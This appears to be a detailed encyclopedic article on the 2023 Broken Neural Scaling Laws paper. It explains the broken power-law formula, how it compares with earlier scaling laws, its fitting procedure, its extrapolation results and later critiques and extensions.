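# Broken Neural Scaling Laws: the 2023 paper by Caballero, Gupta, Rish and Krueger

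## The paper and the scaling formulas it set out to improve

*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2023) is a machine-learning paper by Ethan Caballero, Kshitij Gupta, Irina Rish and David Krueger. It proposes a single formula for how a neural network's performance changes with more computing power, training data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). Researchers call such formulas scaling laws, and most earlier ones describe a steady but slowing improvement. The new formula, the broken neural scaling law (BNSL), joins several curve segments with smooth transitions, so it can also describe performance that gets worse before it gets better, or that improves sharply after a slow start.

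Caballero, Gupta and Rish were at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Krueger then led the Krueger AI Safety Lab (KASL) at the University of Cambridge. The four posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in October 2022. They showed it as a poster at a workshop on machine learning safety at the NeurIPS conference that year, and presented it in 2023 at ICLR, another of the field's main conferences. The paper's range of topics grew over time. The workshop abstract lists vision, language, image generation, arithmetic and reinforcement learning. The ICLR abstract adds robotics, molecules and adversarial robustness, among others, and the seventeenth arXiv version, from July 2023, adds pruning, quantization, distillation and fairness. The details below follow that version.

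### Predicting large runs from small ones

Developers want scaling laws because large training runs cost too much to repeat with different settings. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, used about 25,000 hours on Google's TPU chips to produce twenty curves for machine translation. Their largest training set held 512 million sentence pairs, while other researchers had already trained translation systems on 25 billion examples. Researchers usually train a series of small networks, fit a formula to the results, and use it to choose the design and settings of the large one, as Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) describe in *(Mis)Fitting*.

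Most scaling laws build on the power law, y = b·x^(−c), where y is a measure of error, x is the quantity that grows, b sets the overall level and c sets the rate of improvement. If b = 8 and c = 0.5, the error with 100 training examples is 8/√100, or 0.8. It falls to 0.4 with 400 examples, 0.2 with 1,600 and 0.1 with 6,400, so every fourfold increase in data halves the error. On ordinary axes, these points follow a curve that falls steeply and then flattens. On logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal multiplications, each step goes the same distance right and the same distance down, so the points lie on a straight line of slope −0.5. Someone with only these four measurements could extend the line to predict an error of 0.05 at 25,600 examples.

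Real exponents tend to be much smaller. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) measured c at about 0.076 for the number of parameters in a language model. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss (a penalty for poor predictions of the next piece of text) by 0.95, and halving the loss takes roughly 9,000 times as many parameters. This trend held across six orders of magnitude in parameter count. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, Lu (2026) still counts predictable progress despite diminishing returns as the ordinary merit of scaling laws.

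A formula can fit known data points well but extrapolate badly beyond them. Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) give an example from image classification in *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*. They pretrained a network on growing subsets of a collection of 300 million images and fitted several power laws, each with an added constant, to the resulting error rates. The exponents ranged from −0.24 to −0.40, yet the curves nearly coincided over the range of the fit, which went up to 500 million examples seen. An exponent of −0.24 fitted those points best, but −0.40 gave the best predictions beyond a billion examples. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues concluded that researchers should judge a scaling law by its error on measurements kept out of the fit, and they released a benchmark for doing so, which Caballero and colleagues later used.

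The y in a scaling law can measure upstream or downstream performance. Upstream performance is performance on the kind of data used in pretraining, the long first phase of training on a broad collection. Downstream performance is performance on other tasks afterwards, such as naming bird species from five labelled photographs of each. The two often improve together. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss on unfamiliar kinds of text stayed a roughly constant amount above its loss on the familiar kind. But one can also improve while the other gets worse. In *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021), Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues found that a heavier penalty on large weights in an image classifier's final layer made it worse at its pretraining task and better at new ones. A law for upstream loss alone may therefore fail to predict the downstream performance a developer wants to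 forecast.

### The formulas M1 to M4

Caballero and colleagues compared their formula with four earlier ones, whose labels come from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues. Two different formulas have been called M3. In the table, all constants are positive, a is an error floor, and r is the error of random guessing.

| Label | Formula | As x shrinks towards zero | As x grows without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
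| M1 | y = b·x^(−c) | error grows without limit | error falls to zero |
| M2 | y = a + b·x^(−c) | error grows without limit | error levels off at a |
| M3, Zhai's form | y = a + b·(x + d)^(−c) | error levels off at a + b·d^(−c) | error levels off at a |
| M3, Bansal's form | y = b·(1/x + d)^c | error grows without limit | error levels off at b·d^c |
| M4 | (y − a)/(r − y)^g = b·x^(−c) | error levels off at r | error levels off at a |

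M1 is the plain power law. Kaplan and colleagues used this form in their main equations for parameters, data and compute, although Caballero and colleagues credit them with M2. Its weakness is that it predicts error will approach zero with enough scale. No amount of data removes every mistake, because some photographs are mislabeled and some sentences have several good continuations. Kaplan and colleagues themselves expected their lines to flatten eventually.

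M2 adds the floor. Caballero and colleagues trace it to a 1994 conference paper on learning curves by Corinna Cortes and colleagues. With a floor of 0.05, the errors in the example above become 0.85, 0.45, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.10. The first fourfold increase in data removes almost half of the error, but the last removes only a third. On logarithmic axes, the line gradually flattens. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained two translation networks of fixed size on ever larger portions of a German–English dataset, and M2 matched both curves to within 0.6 per cent. In language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, they found exponents mostly between −0.07 and −0.35, whereas theory had predicted −0.5 or −1. Exponents therefore have to be measured, which is one reason the choice of formula matters so much.

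Zhai and colleagues needed another constant because the error of their image classifiers levelled off at both low and high compute. A network trained with almost no compute can still be right occasionally by always naming the most common class, so its error does not rise without limit as it would under M2. Adding d to x shifts the curve sideways and gives it a finite value when x is zero. Caballero and colleagues give this version of M3 in their text.

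The benchmark scores for M3 come from the version by Bansal and colleagues, who reasoned from two limits. When data is scarce, 1/x is much larger than d and the loss follows a power law, with an exponent of about a quarter in their translation experiments. When data is plentiful, the size of the network limits how low the loss can go, and the gap between the loss and that limit shrinks in proportion to 1/x. The transition occurs where x is about 1/d, so a larger network, which has a smaller d, needs more data to reach it.

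Alabdulmohsin and colleagues designed M4 after M2 failed on a toy problem with a known answer. They drew random points from a sphere in 100 dimensions, labelled each point by which side of a dividing plane it lay on, and flipped a fifth of the labels, so that the best achievable error was 0.2. As the number of training points grew, a simple classifier at first did little better than guessing, then improved quickly, and only later settled into a power-law approach to 0.2. M2 recovered the right curve only when fitted to data entirely from the final stage. M4 can represent the early plateau because the right-hand side of its formula is huge when x is tiny, which forces y close to r. If g is zero, M4 becomes M2.

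### Double descent and inflection points

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) showed that across a variety of tasks, test error can fall, rise and fall again as networks get bigger. A similar pattern can appear as a single network trains. According to OpenAI's summary of the work, also titled *Deep double descent*, the peak comes where a network can barely fit its training data. The initial fall and rise match the textbook account, in which a growing model first captures real structure and then starts to fit noise. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) explains that past the peak, larger models fit the training data about equally well but can be more compressible, which is associated with better results on new data. The same paper traces the effect back to about three decades before its rediscovery in 2019. Caballero and colleagues used two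 of Nakkiran's curves as test cases, both from networks trained to translate.

Other curves keep falling but have an inflection point, where the direction in which they bend on ordinary axes changes. For their main example, Caballero and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add four-digit numbers, using between 144 and 1,008 training examples. As the number of examples grows, the error falls slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. Hestness and colleagues had seen a similar delayed start in image classification. With fewer than about 25 pictures for each of 1,000 classes, their networks did little better than guessing, and the error followed the power law only with more pictures. Late, steep improvements in large models are also called emergent abilities.

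Caballero and colleagues show with derivatives which of these shapes each formula can take. The first derivative is the slope of the curve, and it must change sign if error is to fall and then rise. The second derivative gives the direction of bending and must change sign at an inflection point. For M1 the first derivative is −b·c·x^(−c−1), which is negative for every positive x. The second is b·c·(c+1)·x^(−c−2), which is positive for every positive x. No choice of constants will therefore produce a hump or an inflection. M2 differs from M1 only by a constant, which disappears on differentiation. Zhai's form of M3 has x + d where M2 has x, and the signs stay as they were. Bansal's form takes more algebra. Its slope is always negative, and its second derivative works out as

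b·c·(1/x + d)^(c−2)·x^(−4)·(c + 1 + 2·d·x),

a product of positive factors.

M4 is more flexible and can show an inflection. With a = 0, r = 1, g = 1, b = 1 and c = 2, the formula becomes y = 1/(1 + x²). This curve starts nearly flat at the level of guessing, steepens until x is about 0.58, and then flattens. M4 can never show double descent, because y must fall as x rises. The left-hand side of the formula increases with y, since the numerator grows while the denominator shrinks, and the right-hand side decreases with x.

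The proof establishes which curve shapes M1 to M4 can fit, and therefore which they can predict. It doesn't establish that a more flexible formula will predict well, and it is unclear how often the missing shapes occur in practice. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, point out that double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models or vision transformers. They suggest that regularization, the measures developers routinely take against overfitting, may explain this. A formula that can only decrease may therefore have little disadvantage for predicting upstream loss in a well-run training programme. In their ethics statement, Caballero and colleagues argue that existing laws struggle most with downstream performance, and that safety-relevant evaluations, such as tests of how controllable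 a system is, might worsen and then recover as future systems grow. This is a conjecture about systems that did not yet exist, but a developer relying on M1 to M4 could not represent such a curve.

### Earlier broken power laws

Astrophysicists had long used this mathematical form, the smoothly broken power law, to describe quantities that follow one power law up to some point and a steeper or shallower one beyond it. Caballero and colleagues cite a 2017 paper in *Nature* on such a break in the energy spectrum of cosmic-ray electrons and positrons, above which the number of particles falls faster with energy.

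They also found a precedent in machine learning. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pretrained language models on English text and then trained them further on Python code. When code was scarce, networks trained on code alone stopped improving as they grew, whereas pretrained ones went on improving at a gentler slope. In their discussion section Hernandez and colleagues wrote down a possible formula for the loss of the pretrained networks. For a fixed amount of code, and with the exponents they and Kaplan and colleagues had measured, it comes to roughly

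loss ≈ [A·N^(−0.8) + B·N^(−0.38)]^0.095,

where N is the number of parameters and A and B are constants. In small networks the A term dominates and the slope on logarithmic axes is about −0.076. In large ones the B term takes over and the slope eases to about −0.036, with a gradual bend between them. Hernandez and colleagues reached this equation by substituting their estimate of the data gained from pretraining into the earlier formula of Kaplan and colleagues. They mentioned it in passing and never fitted it to measurements.

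## The broken power law, constant by constant

The equation that Hernandez and colleagues wrote down had a single bend and applied to one kind of experiment. Caballero and colleagues proposed a formula that allows any number of bends and any growing quantity on the horizontal axis:

y = a + b·x^(−c0) · ∏ (1 + (x/d_i)^(1/f_i))^(−c_i·f_i)

The product sign ∏ multiplies together the formula's brackets, one for each break, numbered from i = 1 to n. A break is a transition between two power-law segments of different slope.

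| Constant | Role |
|---|---|
| a | the value y approaches as x grows without limit |
| b | the height of the first segment |
| c0 | the steepness of the first segment, whose slope on logarithmic axes is −c0 |
| d_i | the value of x at the centre of break i |
| c_i | the change in steepness at break i |
| f_i | the width of break i |

With no breaks, the product disappears and the formula becomes M2, the power law with a floor. Each break adds three constants, so a curve with n breaks has 3 + 3n constants, which is six for one break and nine for two. The researcher chooses n separately.

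If performance starts at random guessing, c0 is zero and b is the gap between that starting value and a, so the curve starts flat at a + b. A positive c_i makes the curve fall more steeply after the break, and a negative one makes it flatten or rise. A smaller f_i makes the break sharper, so "width" is a less confusing name for f_i than "sharpness", the term Caballero and colleagues use.

### Straight segments on logarithmic axes

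Taking logarithms shows why the formula produces a chain of nearly straight lines. With a = 0 and z = log x, it becomes

log y = log b − c0·z − Σ c_i·f_i·log(1 + e^((z − log d_i)/f_i)).

The first two terms form a straight line with slope −c0. Each term in the sum contributes almost nothing when x is far below d_i, because the exponential is close to zero and the logarithm of 1 is zero. When x is far above d_i, the 1 is negligible and the term is close to c_i·(z − log d_i), another straight line. The formula has the width f_i in two places so that it cancels out here. After the first break the slope is −(c0 + c1), after the second it is −(c0 + c1 + c2), and so on. If a is not zero, the straight segments appear in a plot of y − a.

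The width f_i determines how quickly the slope changes around break i. Differentiating the term for that break shows that the middle 80 per cent of the change happens between x = d_i/9^f_i and x = d_i·9^f_i. For a break at 1,000, that range is about 800 to 1,250 with a width of 0.1, and about 110 to 9,000 with a width of 1.

A simple example has a = 0, b = 1, c0 = 0, c1 = 0.5 and d1 = 1,000. The error starts at 1, stays flat, and then falls with a slope of −0.5.

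| x | y if f1 = 0.1 | y if f1 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.953 |
| 1,000 | 0.966 | 0.707 |
| 10,000 | 0.316 | 0.302 |
| 100,000 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The two curves start and end together and differ mainly around the break. On ordinary axes, the sharp curve has an inflection point at about x = 1,200. The wide curve has none, because a one-break curve that starts flat can have an inflection point only if f1 is below 1. By x = 100 the wide curve has dropped by almost 5 per cent, so a wide break can give some warning. However, Caballero cautioned in a forum comment that using this warning takes a very large number of training runs.

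Some earlier formulas are one-break BNSLs that restrict the width f1, which BNSL leaves free. Both versions of M3 have f1 = 1, and M4 with g = 1 has f1 = 1/c1.

Double descent needs a second break. With c0 = 0.3, c1 = −0.5 and c2 = 0.6, the three segments have slopes of −0.3, +0.2 and −0.4. Suppose b = 1, the breaks are at 100 and 10,000, and both have a width of 0.1. The error falls from 1 at x = 1 to about 0.26 at x = 100, rises to about 0.6 at x = 10,000, and falls again to 0.1 at x = 1,000,000. Caballero and colleagues used such a two-break curve for translation networks of increasing width.

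The fitted constants can also be used to measure features of a loss curve. In *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) fitted a one-break BNSL to the loss of language models during training. Each model's loss fell quickly until an abrupt slowdown, so c1 was negative. They took the step of the slowdown from d1, the loss at that point from b·d1^(−c0), and the later rate of improvement from c0 + c1. In their smallest model, with 14 million parameters, the slowdown came at step 5,900 and a loss of 4.05, and each doubling of training after that cut the loss by only 0.9 per cent. In OLMo-7B, with 7 billion parameters, it came at step 4,600 and a loss of 2.64, and each doubling cut the loss by 3.6 per cent. The three measurements typically reproduced a model's final loss to within 1 per cent. They summarise curves already observed and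 do not by themselves explain why the slowdown happens, which Mircea and colleagues investigated separately.

### Fitting the constants

The constants in a BNSL interact, and no simple calculation gives the best values. Caballero and colleagues used nonlinear least squares, a method that starts from a guess and adjusts all the constants step by step to shrink the squared gaps between curve and data. From a poor guess, it can end at values that fit better than any close to them but worse than others further away. They therefore began with a grid search, which tries combinations of coarsely spaced values, and used the best combination as the starting point. The computation needed grows quickly with the number of constants. With five candidate values per constant, a one-break curve has 15,625 combinations and a two-break curve has almost two million.

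Both steps minimize squared differences between logarithms, so that a given percentage error should count equally at any scale. But for numerical stability, Caballero and colleagues added 1 to each measurement and prediction before taking the logarithm. When y is an error rate, this makes the fit depend mostly on the high-error points, which usually come from the smallest runs. Predicting 0.02 where the truth is 0.01 counts about an eightieth as much as predicting 0.2 where the truth is 0.1, though both are off by a factor of two. To score extrapolations, they used root mean squared logarithmic error (RMSLE) with plain logarithms. An RMSLE of 0.02 means an error of about 2 per cent.

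To choose n, the number of breaks, Caballero and colleagues suggest splitting the points available for fitting and setting aside the few at the largest scales as a validation set. They fit curves with different values of n to the remaining points and keep the n that best predicts the validation set. The validation points are separate from the held-out points used to test the final extrapolation. This procedure can find breaks too slight to notice by eye, but it can't detect a break that lies beyond the available data.

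The same validation set can help decide whether to discard early points. If a curve has a very sharp break followed by a very smooth one, the points before the sharp break may contain little information about what comes later. A researcher who only wants to extrapolate can crop them and fit a single break to the rest. Cropping isn't always wise, though. In one of the paper's examples, on distillation (training a network to imitate another), only one fitted point lay beyond the last break. A single point can't determine a slope, so the fit needed information from the earlier points.

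Some data need conversion before a BNSL can be fitted. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) used a one-break BNSL as a baseline for predicting a language model's accuracy on a task from its average loss. Accuracy rises as loss falls, so the curve described the error, 1 minus accuracy, as a function of a constant divided by the loss. The resulting accuracies also had to be clipped to lie between 0 and 1, since the formula does not keep them in that range. An ordinary BNSL fit also does not provide a measure of its uncertainty.

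### What a good fit proves

Caballero and colleagues concede that a BNSL with enough power-law segments can fit any smooth curve of one variable, much as short straight lines can trace a circle. So a close match to known data is weak evidence that the formula describes how networks improve. They rely instead on two empirical claims, that a few breaks usually suffice and that the fitted curves extrapolate well.

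An early commenter on the LessWrong post *Ethan Caballero on Broken Neural Scaling Laws* called the formula "overparameterized without causal justification". The commenter accepted that it could fit known data but doubted that the sharpness of breaks was regular enough to help with prediction. The objection has some merit where data are scarce. One of the paper's curves uses GPT-3 results at eight model sizes, with one held out, so a one-break BNSL has six constants to fit to seven points. Another curve, for the length of a model's input, has only four points in total. If one was held out, a curve with six free constants could pass exactly through the other three in infinitely many ways. Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that a small sample may not be enough, and that organisations with more computing power may therefore get better forecasts.

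Even simpler formulas have this problem. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, studied the widely used Chinchilla formula,

loss = E + A1·N^(−α1) + A2·D^(−α2),

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and the other five symbols are constants. On artificial data they found two sets of constants that both came within 1 per cent of the best possible fitting score. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the two curves differed by a factor of 74.6 in the compute needed to reach the same loss. Mlodozeniec and Frei also examined four published sets of training runs. The usual method for this formula, which likewise adjusts constants from a grid of starting points, missed the best possible score by between 2 and 180 per cent. They did not test BNSL, but its extra constants give no reason to expect less ambiguity.

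Two different sets of BNSL constants can describe exactly the same curve, so no measurement could tell them apart. The M2 curve y = a + b·x^(−c) is a BNSL with no breaks and a floor at a. It can also be written as a one-break BNSL with no floor term, in which c0 = c, c1 = −c and f1 = 1/c, so that the slope gradually approaches zero.

A fitted break therefore need not correspond to any event in training. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, trained models to predict how a robot's surroundings change as it acts, and fitted a one-break BNSL to their prediction error in simulated scenes. The fitted break was at 2.6 × 10^36 arithmetic operations, about 27 trillion times the compute of their largest run. Its width was 3.11 and its change in slope was about 25,000, so beyond the break the error would fall almost vertically towards its floor. Nobody should expect that fall,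 because the fit used only the far edge of the break, which supplied the gentle curvature needed over the measured range.

### Several inputs at once

A BNSL has one input, x, but developers usually change several things together. A larger network generally gets more data and a different learning rate (the size of the adjustments made during training). In May 2026, *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini, Krueger and Rish) extended the formula to several inputs and called the result the unified neural scaling law (UNSL).

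Its basic component replaces x with a product of powers of the inputs. For a network with N parameters and D training examples, the component with one break is

K = b·N^(−p)·D^(−q) · (1 + (N^r·D^s/d)^(1/|f|))^(−f).

On logarithmic axes, this describes two nearly flat surfaces joined by a smooth fold. The fold, or break, lies where N^r·D^s = d, so its position along one input can depend on the other. If r = 1, s = −1 and d = 0.05, for example, the break is at 1 billion parameters when there are 20 billion training examples, and at 2 billion parameters when there are 40 billion. When only one input varies, K reduces to a BNSL without the floor.

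The full UNSL combines several of these components. Some represent bottlenecks, such as the loss that remains when data are plentiful but the network is too small. Others represent harm from overfitting or a badly chosen setting, such as too high a learning rate. A constant sets the floor, as in BNSL. The formula sets a ceiling A, such as the error of random guessing, by using 1/(1/K + 1/A), which stays below A however large K becomes.

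All this takes more work to fit than a BNSL. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues ran an optimizer for 20,000 steps from each of 20 random starting points and kept the result with the lowest training error. They also penalized large exponents. Before taking logarithms, they added a constant of only 10^(−16), small enough to avoid the distorted weighting of the 2023 procedure.

They compared UNSL with the Chinchilla formula, a formula by Muennighoff and colleagues for training repeatedly on limited data, and three simplified versions of UNSL. UNSL extrapolated most accurately on 14 of 23 image-classification tasks (60.87 per cent) and 8 of 9 language tasks (88.89 per cent). The runners-up, both simplified versions of UNSL, were most accurate on 21.74 per cent of the image tasks and 11.11 per cent of the language tasks. Neither the Chinchilla formula nor the Muennighoff formula was the most accurate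 on any task.

UNSL often beat the outside formulas by a wide margin. When data, training steps and model size all varied, its error on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, was 0.017. The formula by Muennighoff and colleagues, which was designed for language models, had an error of 0.254. The gap was smaller on language-model loss, where UNSL's error was 0.0078 and theirs was 0.0624, eight times as large. The best simplified version of UNSL had errors of 0.022 and 0.0149 on the same two tests, so most of UNSL's advantage over the outside formulas came from features it shares with its simplified versions.

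Zholus and colleagues obtained a less favourable result for UNSL. They fitted a simplified version with 19 constants to 47 measurements from models of up to 2 billion parameters, then predicted the errors of models with 4 and 8 billion. The predictions were off by an average of 0.0014 on recordings of a real robot and 0.0057 in simulation. A plain power law with a floor was off by 0.0020 and 0.0037. A four-constant formula whose exponent changes gradually with compute was the most accurate in both settings, at 0.0006 and 0.0014. The test covered only one family of models, and Zholus and colleagues left out UNSL's terms for overfitting and training settings because each model saw its data once.

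### Reversals as sums of power laws

Caballero, Jaini and colleagues also found a regularity that bears on the 2023 formula. Where performance changes direction, the curve always seemed to behave like a sum of power laws, one falling and one rising. As the learning rate increases, for instance, the benefit of faster learning shrinks while the harm from unstable training grows. The sum is

y = b·x^(−c0) + g·x^h,

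with b, g, c0 and h all positive. Taking the first term outside gives

y = b·x^(−c0) · (1 + (g/b)·x^(c0 + h)).

This is a one-break BNSL with a = 0. Inside the bracket, x has the power c0 + h, which must equal 1/f1, so f1 = 1/(c0 + h). The bracket has an exponent of 1, so −c1·f1 = 1 and c1 = −(c0 + h). Hence f1 = 1/|c1|, which means that the change in slope fixes the width of the break, and a larger change makes a sharper turn. The break is where the two terms are equal, so the curve there is twice as high as either term.

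The first turn in the double-descent example above does not follow this rule. Its slope changes from −0.3 to +0.2, so |c1| is 0.5 and the width should be 2, but the example used 0.1. With a width of 2 and no second break, the lowest error would be about 0.49, near x = 225, instead of 0.26 near x = 100. The middle 80 per cent of the change in slope would also span a 6,561-fold range of x.

Caballero, Jaini and colleagues report that transitions to or from a flat stretch also follow sums of this kind. When a curve leaves the level of random guessing, 1/y behaves as a sum, and the same algebra again gives f1 = 1/c1. The one-break example with c1 = 0.5 would then also have a width of 2, and its error at x = 1,000 would be 0.5, lower than either value in the table. An inflection requires a width below 1, so such a curve would have one only if c1 exceeded 1.

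The 2023 formula includes all of these curves, so none of this makes it wrong. But if the rule holds, the width at a reversal doesn't need to be a free constant, and leaving it free can lead to fitting noise. If both turns of a double descent obeyed the rule, a two-break curve would need seven constants instead of nine.

One experiment tested whether the restriction helps. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues trained a small network while varying the learning rate, the spread of its initial weights and the number of training steps. They compared UNSL with a version that lacked the sums for harmful settings but had the same number of constants. On the fitted points, the error was 0.0349 for UNSL and 0.0380 for the other version, a reduction of only 8 per cent. On the held-out points, the errors were 0.0511 and 0.0809, a reduction of 37 per cent. This is good evidence for the restriction when training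 settings cause the reversal, but it doesn't establish that the peak in double descent follows the same rule.

Other breaks do need a free width. In another experiment, a network learned to tell whether four particular digits in a string of 40 contained an odd or even number of 1s. When Caballero, Jaini and colleagues tied the break's width to its change in slope, the formula fitted and extrapolated poorly over part of the range. Letting the width vary independently corrected this.

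## How accurately the formula extrapolates

A BNSL with enough breaks can fit almost any known curve, so it should be judged by how well it predicts held-out points. Caballero and colleagues' main test used a benchmark released by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues. It has 72 curves for image classification and 20 for language, all plotted against the amount of training data. Each formula is fitted to the points at smaller scales and scored on its predictions at larger ones.

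The image curves come from six networks, which are either convolutional networks called BiT, vision transformers, or MLP-Mixers, a simpler alternative to transformers. After pretraining on growing sets of photographs, each network had to classify new pictures from ImageNet, CIFAR-100, Birds 200 and Caltech101, given only 5, 10 or 25 labelled examples per class. Ten of the language curves show error rates on tasks from BIG-Bench, a large set of tests for language models. Another five show the loss of language models, and five show the loss of translation networks.

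The measure of accuracy is

RMSLE = √[(1/N) · Σ (log y_i − log ŷ_i)²],

where N is the number of held-out points, y_i is a measurement and ŷ_i is the prediction for it. Squaring gives large misses extra weight. If three predictions are 1 per cent too high and a fourth is 10 per cent too high, the RMSLE is 0.048, although the average miss is only 3.25 per cent.

| Formula | Image curves on which it was most accurate | Language curves on which it was most accurate |
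|---|---|---|
| M1 | 2 (2.78%) | 2 (10%) |
| M2 | 3 (4.17%) | 1 (5%) |
| M3 | 7 (9.72%) | 2 (10%) |
| M4 | 10 (13.89%) | 0 |
| BNSL | 50 (69.44%) | 15 (75%) |

BNSL extrapolated most accurately on 65 of the 92 curves. If its extra constants had mostly fitted noise, it should have extrapolated less accurately than the simpler formulas far more often.

BNSL was sometimes much more accurate than the other formulas. For the larger BiT network on ImageNet, with 10 examples per class, its error was 0.0067, compared with 0.031 for M4 and 0.127 for M1. On one translation curve, its error was 0.0014, a fifteenth of M4's.

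### Where it failed

The results varied between collections. BNSL was the most accurate formula on 16 of the 18 Birds curves and 15 of the 18 ImageNet curves, but on only 11 for CIFAR-100 and 8 for Caltech101. Its worst failures were with MLP-Mixers on Caltech101, where it was the least accurate of the five formulas on five of the six curves. For the smaller Mixer, MiX/B/16, with 25 examples per class, its error was 0.193, while M1, M2 and M3 all had errors of 0.083. With 5 examples per class, however, BNSL's error for the same network was 0.019, and the next best formula's was 0.073.

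Caballero and colleagues suggest that the fitted points in the failed Caltech101 plots ended near or before a break. There were too few points to distinguish a real break from noise. They give the same explanation for the failures on BIG-Bench, where BNSL's error on one unit-conversion task was 0.0107 and M3's was 0.0015. The explanation is plausible, since M1 has no break to misplace, but they arrived at it after seeing the held-out points. A forecaster would not have those points and would have no obvious reason to trust the 5-example prediction more than the 25-example one.

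Counting wins also makes the evidence look more precise than it is. For the larger Mixer on CIFAR-100 with 10 examples per class, BNSL won with an error of 0.0475 against 0.0485 for M3, each with a margin of ±0.0026. Those margins reflect how much the error varies among the held-out points of one curve, not how much the result would change if someone retrained the networks. The margin is zero for all five translation curves, which suggests that each had only one held-out point. The 72 image results are also not independent, because each network appears three times on each collection, with different numbers of examples.

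### A second set of fits

Caballero and colleagues took the errors for M1 to M4 from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, who had proposed M4 and had every reason to fit it well, rather than fitting those formulas themselves. This answers the suspicion that they fitted the competing formulas poorly to favor BNSL. But it also means that BNSL was fitted with a different procedure, which could account for some of its advantage.

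In a later study, *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025), Lee, Lee and colleagues tested all five formulas on the same 92 curves. The table gives the average RMSLE for each group of curves. The M4 figures in the two papers match to within rounding, so they share one column.

| Curves | M4 | BNSL, Caballero and colleagues | BNSL, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
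| ImageNet (18) | 0.0158 | 0.0059 | 0.0121 |
| Birds 200 (18) | 0.0302 | 0.0158 | 0.0242 |
| CIFAR-100 (18) | 0.0315 | 0.0278 | 0.0351 |
| Caltech101 (18) | 0.0886 | 0.0769 | 0.0911 |
| Translation (5) | 0.0208 | 0.0099 | 0.0184 |
| Language-model loss (5) | 0.0009 | 0.0007 | 0.0016 |
| BIG-Bench (10) | 0.0123 | 0.0068 | 0.0164 |

In the original fits, BNSL has a lower average error than M4 in every row. In the later fits, its average error is lower than M4's in only three of the seven rows, and on BIG-Bench it is the worst of the five formulas. Over all 72 image curves, its average error is about 24 per cent lower than M4's in the original fits, but only 2 per cent lower in the later ones (0.0406 against 0.0415).

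Both sets of results used the same curves and the same measure, so the difference probably comes from the fitting. Fitting a BNSL requires decisions that fitting M4 does not, such as how many breaks to allow and whether to discard early points. Lee and colleagues chose the number of breaks by cross-validation, which tests each choice on points held out from the fitting data. The original results may show what BNSL can do with careful fitting, and the later ones may show what another group should expect from routine use.

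### Curves from published papers

Caballero and colleagues also fitted BNSL to results from other groups' papers, on subjects ranging from the board game Connect Four to the forces inside aspirin molecules. Every plot includes at least one point held out from the fit. The variety of subjects makes it unlikely that the formula suits only one type of network or task.

Nearly all of these tests show BNSL alone, so they provide less evidence about whether it beats simpler formulas. One exception uses the vision transformers of Zhai and colleagues, with training compute on the horizontal axis. When the networks learned ImageNet from 10 examples per class, BNSL had an error of 0.0088 and M3 had 0.0147. When the networks received further training on ImageNet, the two formulas were effectively tied, with errors of 0.0054 for BNSL and 0.0057 for M3, each plus or minus about 0.0035.

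The choice of examples is a more serious problem. In the test on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, the held-out version was more than ten times as large as any version used for fitting. Caballero and colleagues explain that they included tasks on which eight model sizes were enough for an accurate prediction. They write that results on many other tasks vary so much between training runs that a forecast would need considerably more than seven points. The published plots therefore show that such forecasts can succeed, but not how often. The four-point test on the length of a model's input gives even less information.

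The longest extrapolation concerns OpenAI's GPT-4. Caballero and colleagues fitted a BNSL to small models trained with less than a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They then used the fit to estimate how well GPT-4 would predict OpenAI's internal code, which GPT-4 had not been trained on. The estimate was accurate, but it covered only a single point, which OpenAI had already published.

OpenAI had also predicted that point with a simpler formula. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), its researchers fitted M2, a power law with a floor, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. They made their forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began. Caballero and colleagues extrapolated over a longer range, but did so afterwards. Since M2 is a BNSL with no breaks, the GPT-4 result gives no reason to prefer a formula with breaks.

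### Tests on other data

Lee and colleagues also tested three collections of curves outside the original benchmark. On 24 curves from small language models called nanoGPT, BNSL's average error was 0.030 and M4's was 0.036. M1 to M4 cannot represent the shape of double descent. On 16 double-descent curves from Nakkiran and colleagues, BNSL's average error was 0.047 and M4's was 0.091.

The third collection, ColPret, gave the opposite result. It contains 192 curves of language-model performance against the amount of training data, with between 10 and 1,000 points each. BNSL had the highest average error of the five formulas, at 0.100, compared with 0.041 for M4 and 0.073 for the plain power law. A few very bad fits can dominate such an average, so BNSL may have done reasonably well on most of the curves. But even occasional bad fits matter to a developer who needs a forecast for one expensive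 model.

Lee and colleagues also point out a weakness in how BNSL handles double descent. If the fitted points end while the error is rising, the last segment slopes upwards, and the formula predicts that the error will rise forever. They argue that such curves usually come down again. Their own method is a neural network trained on 1.6 million artificial curves to extrapolate, and it gives a range of likely values instead of a single prediction. Its average error was 0.034 on the double-descent curves and 0.027 on ColPret.

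That network predicts an eventual fall because every rise in its artificial curves is followed by one. This assumption is sensible for double descent but would be dangerous for a safety test on which larger models really do keep getting worse. BNSL instead extends the latest trend, and the fitted points alone are not enough to determine which approach is right.

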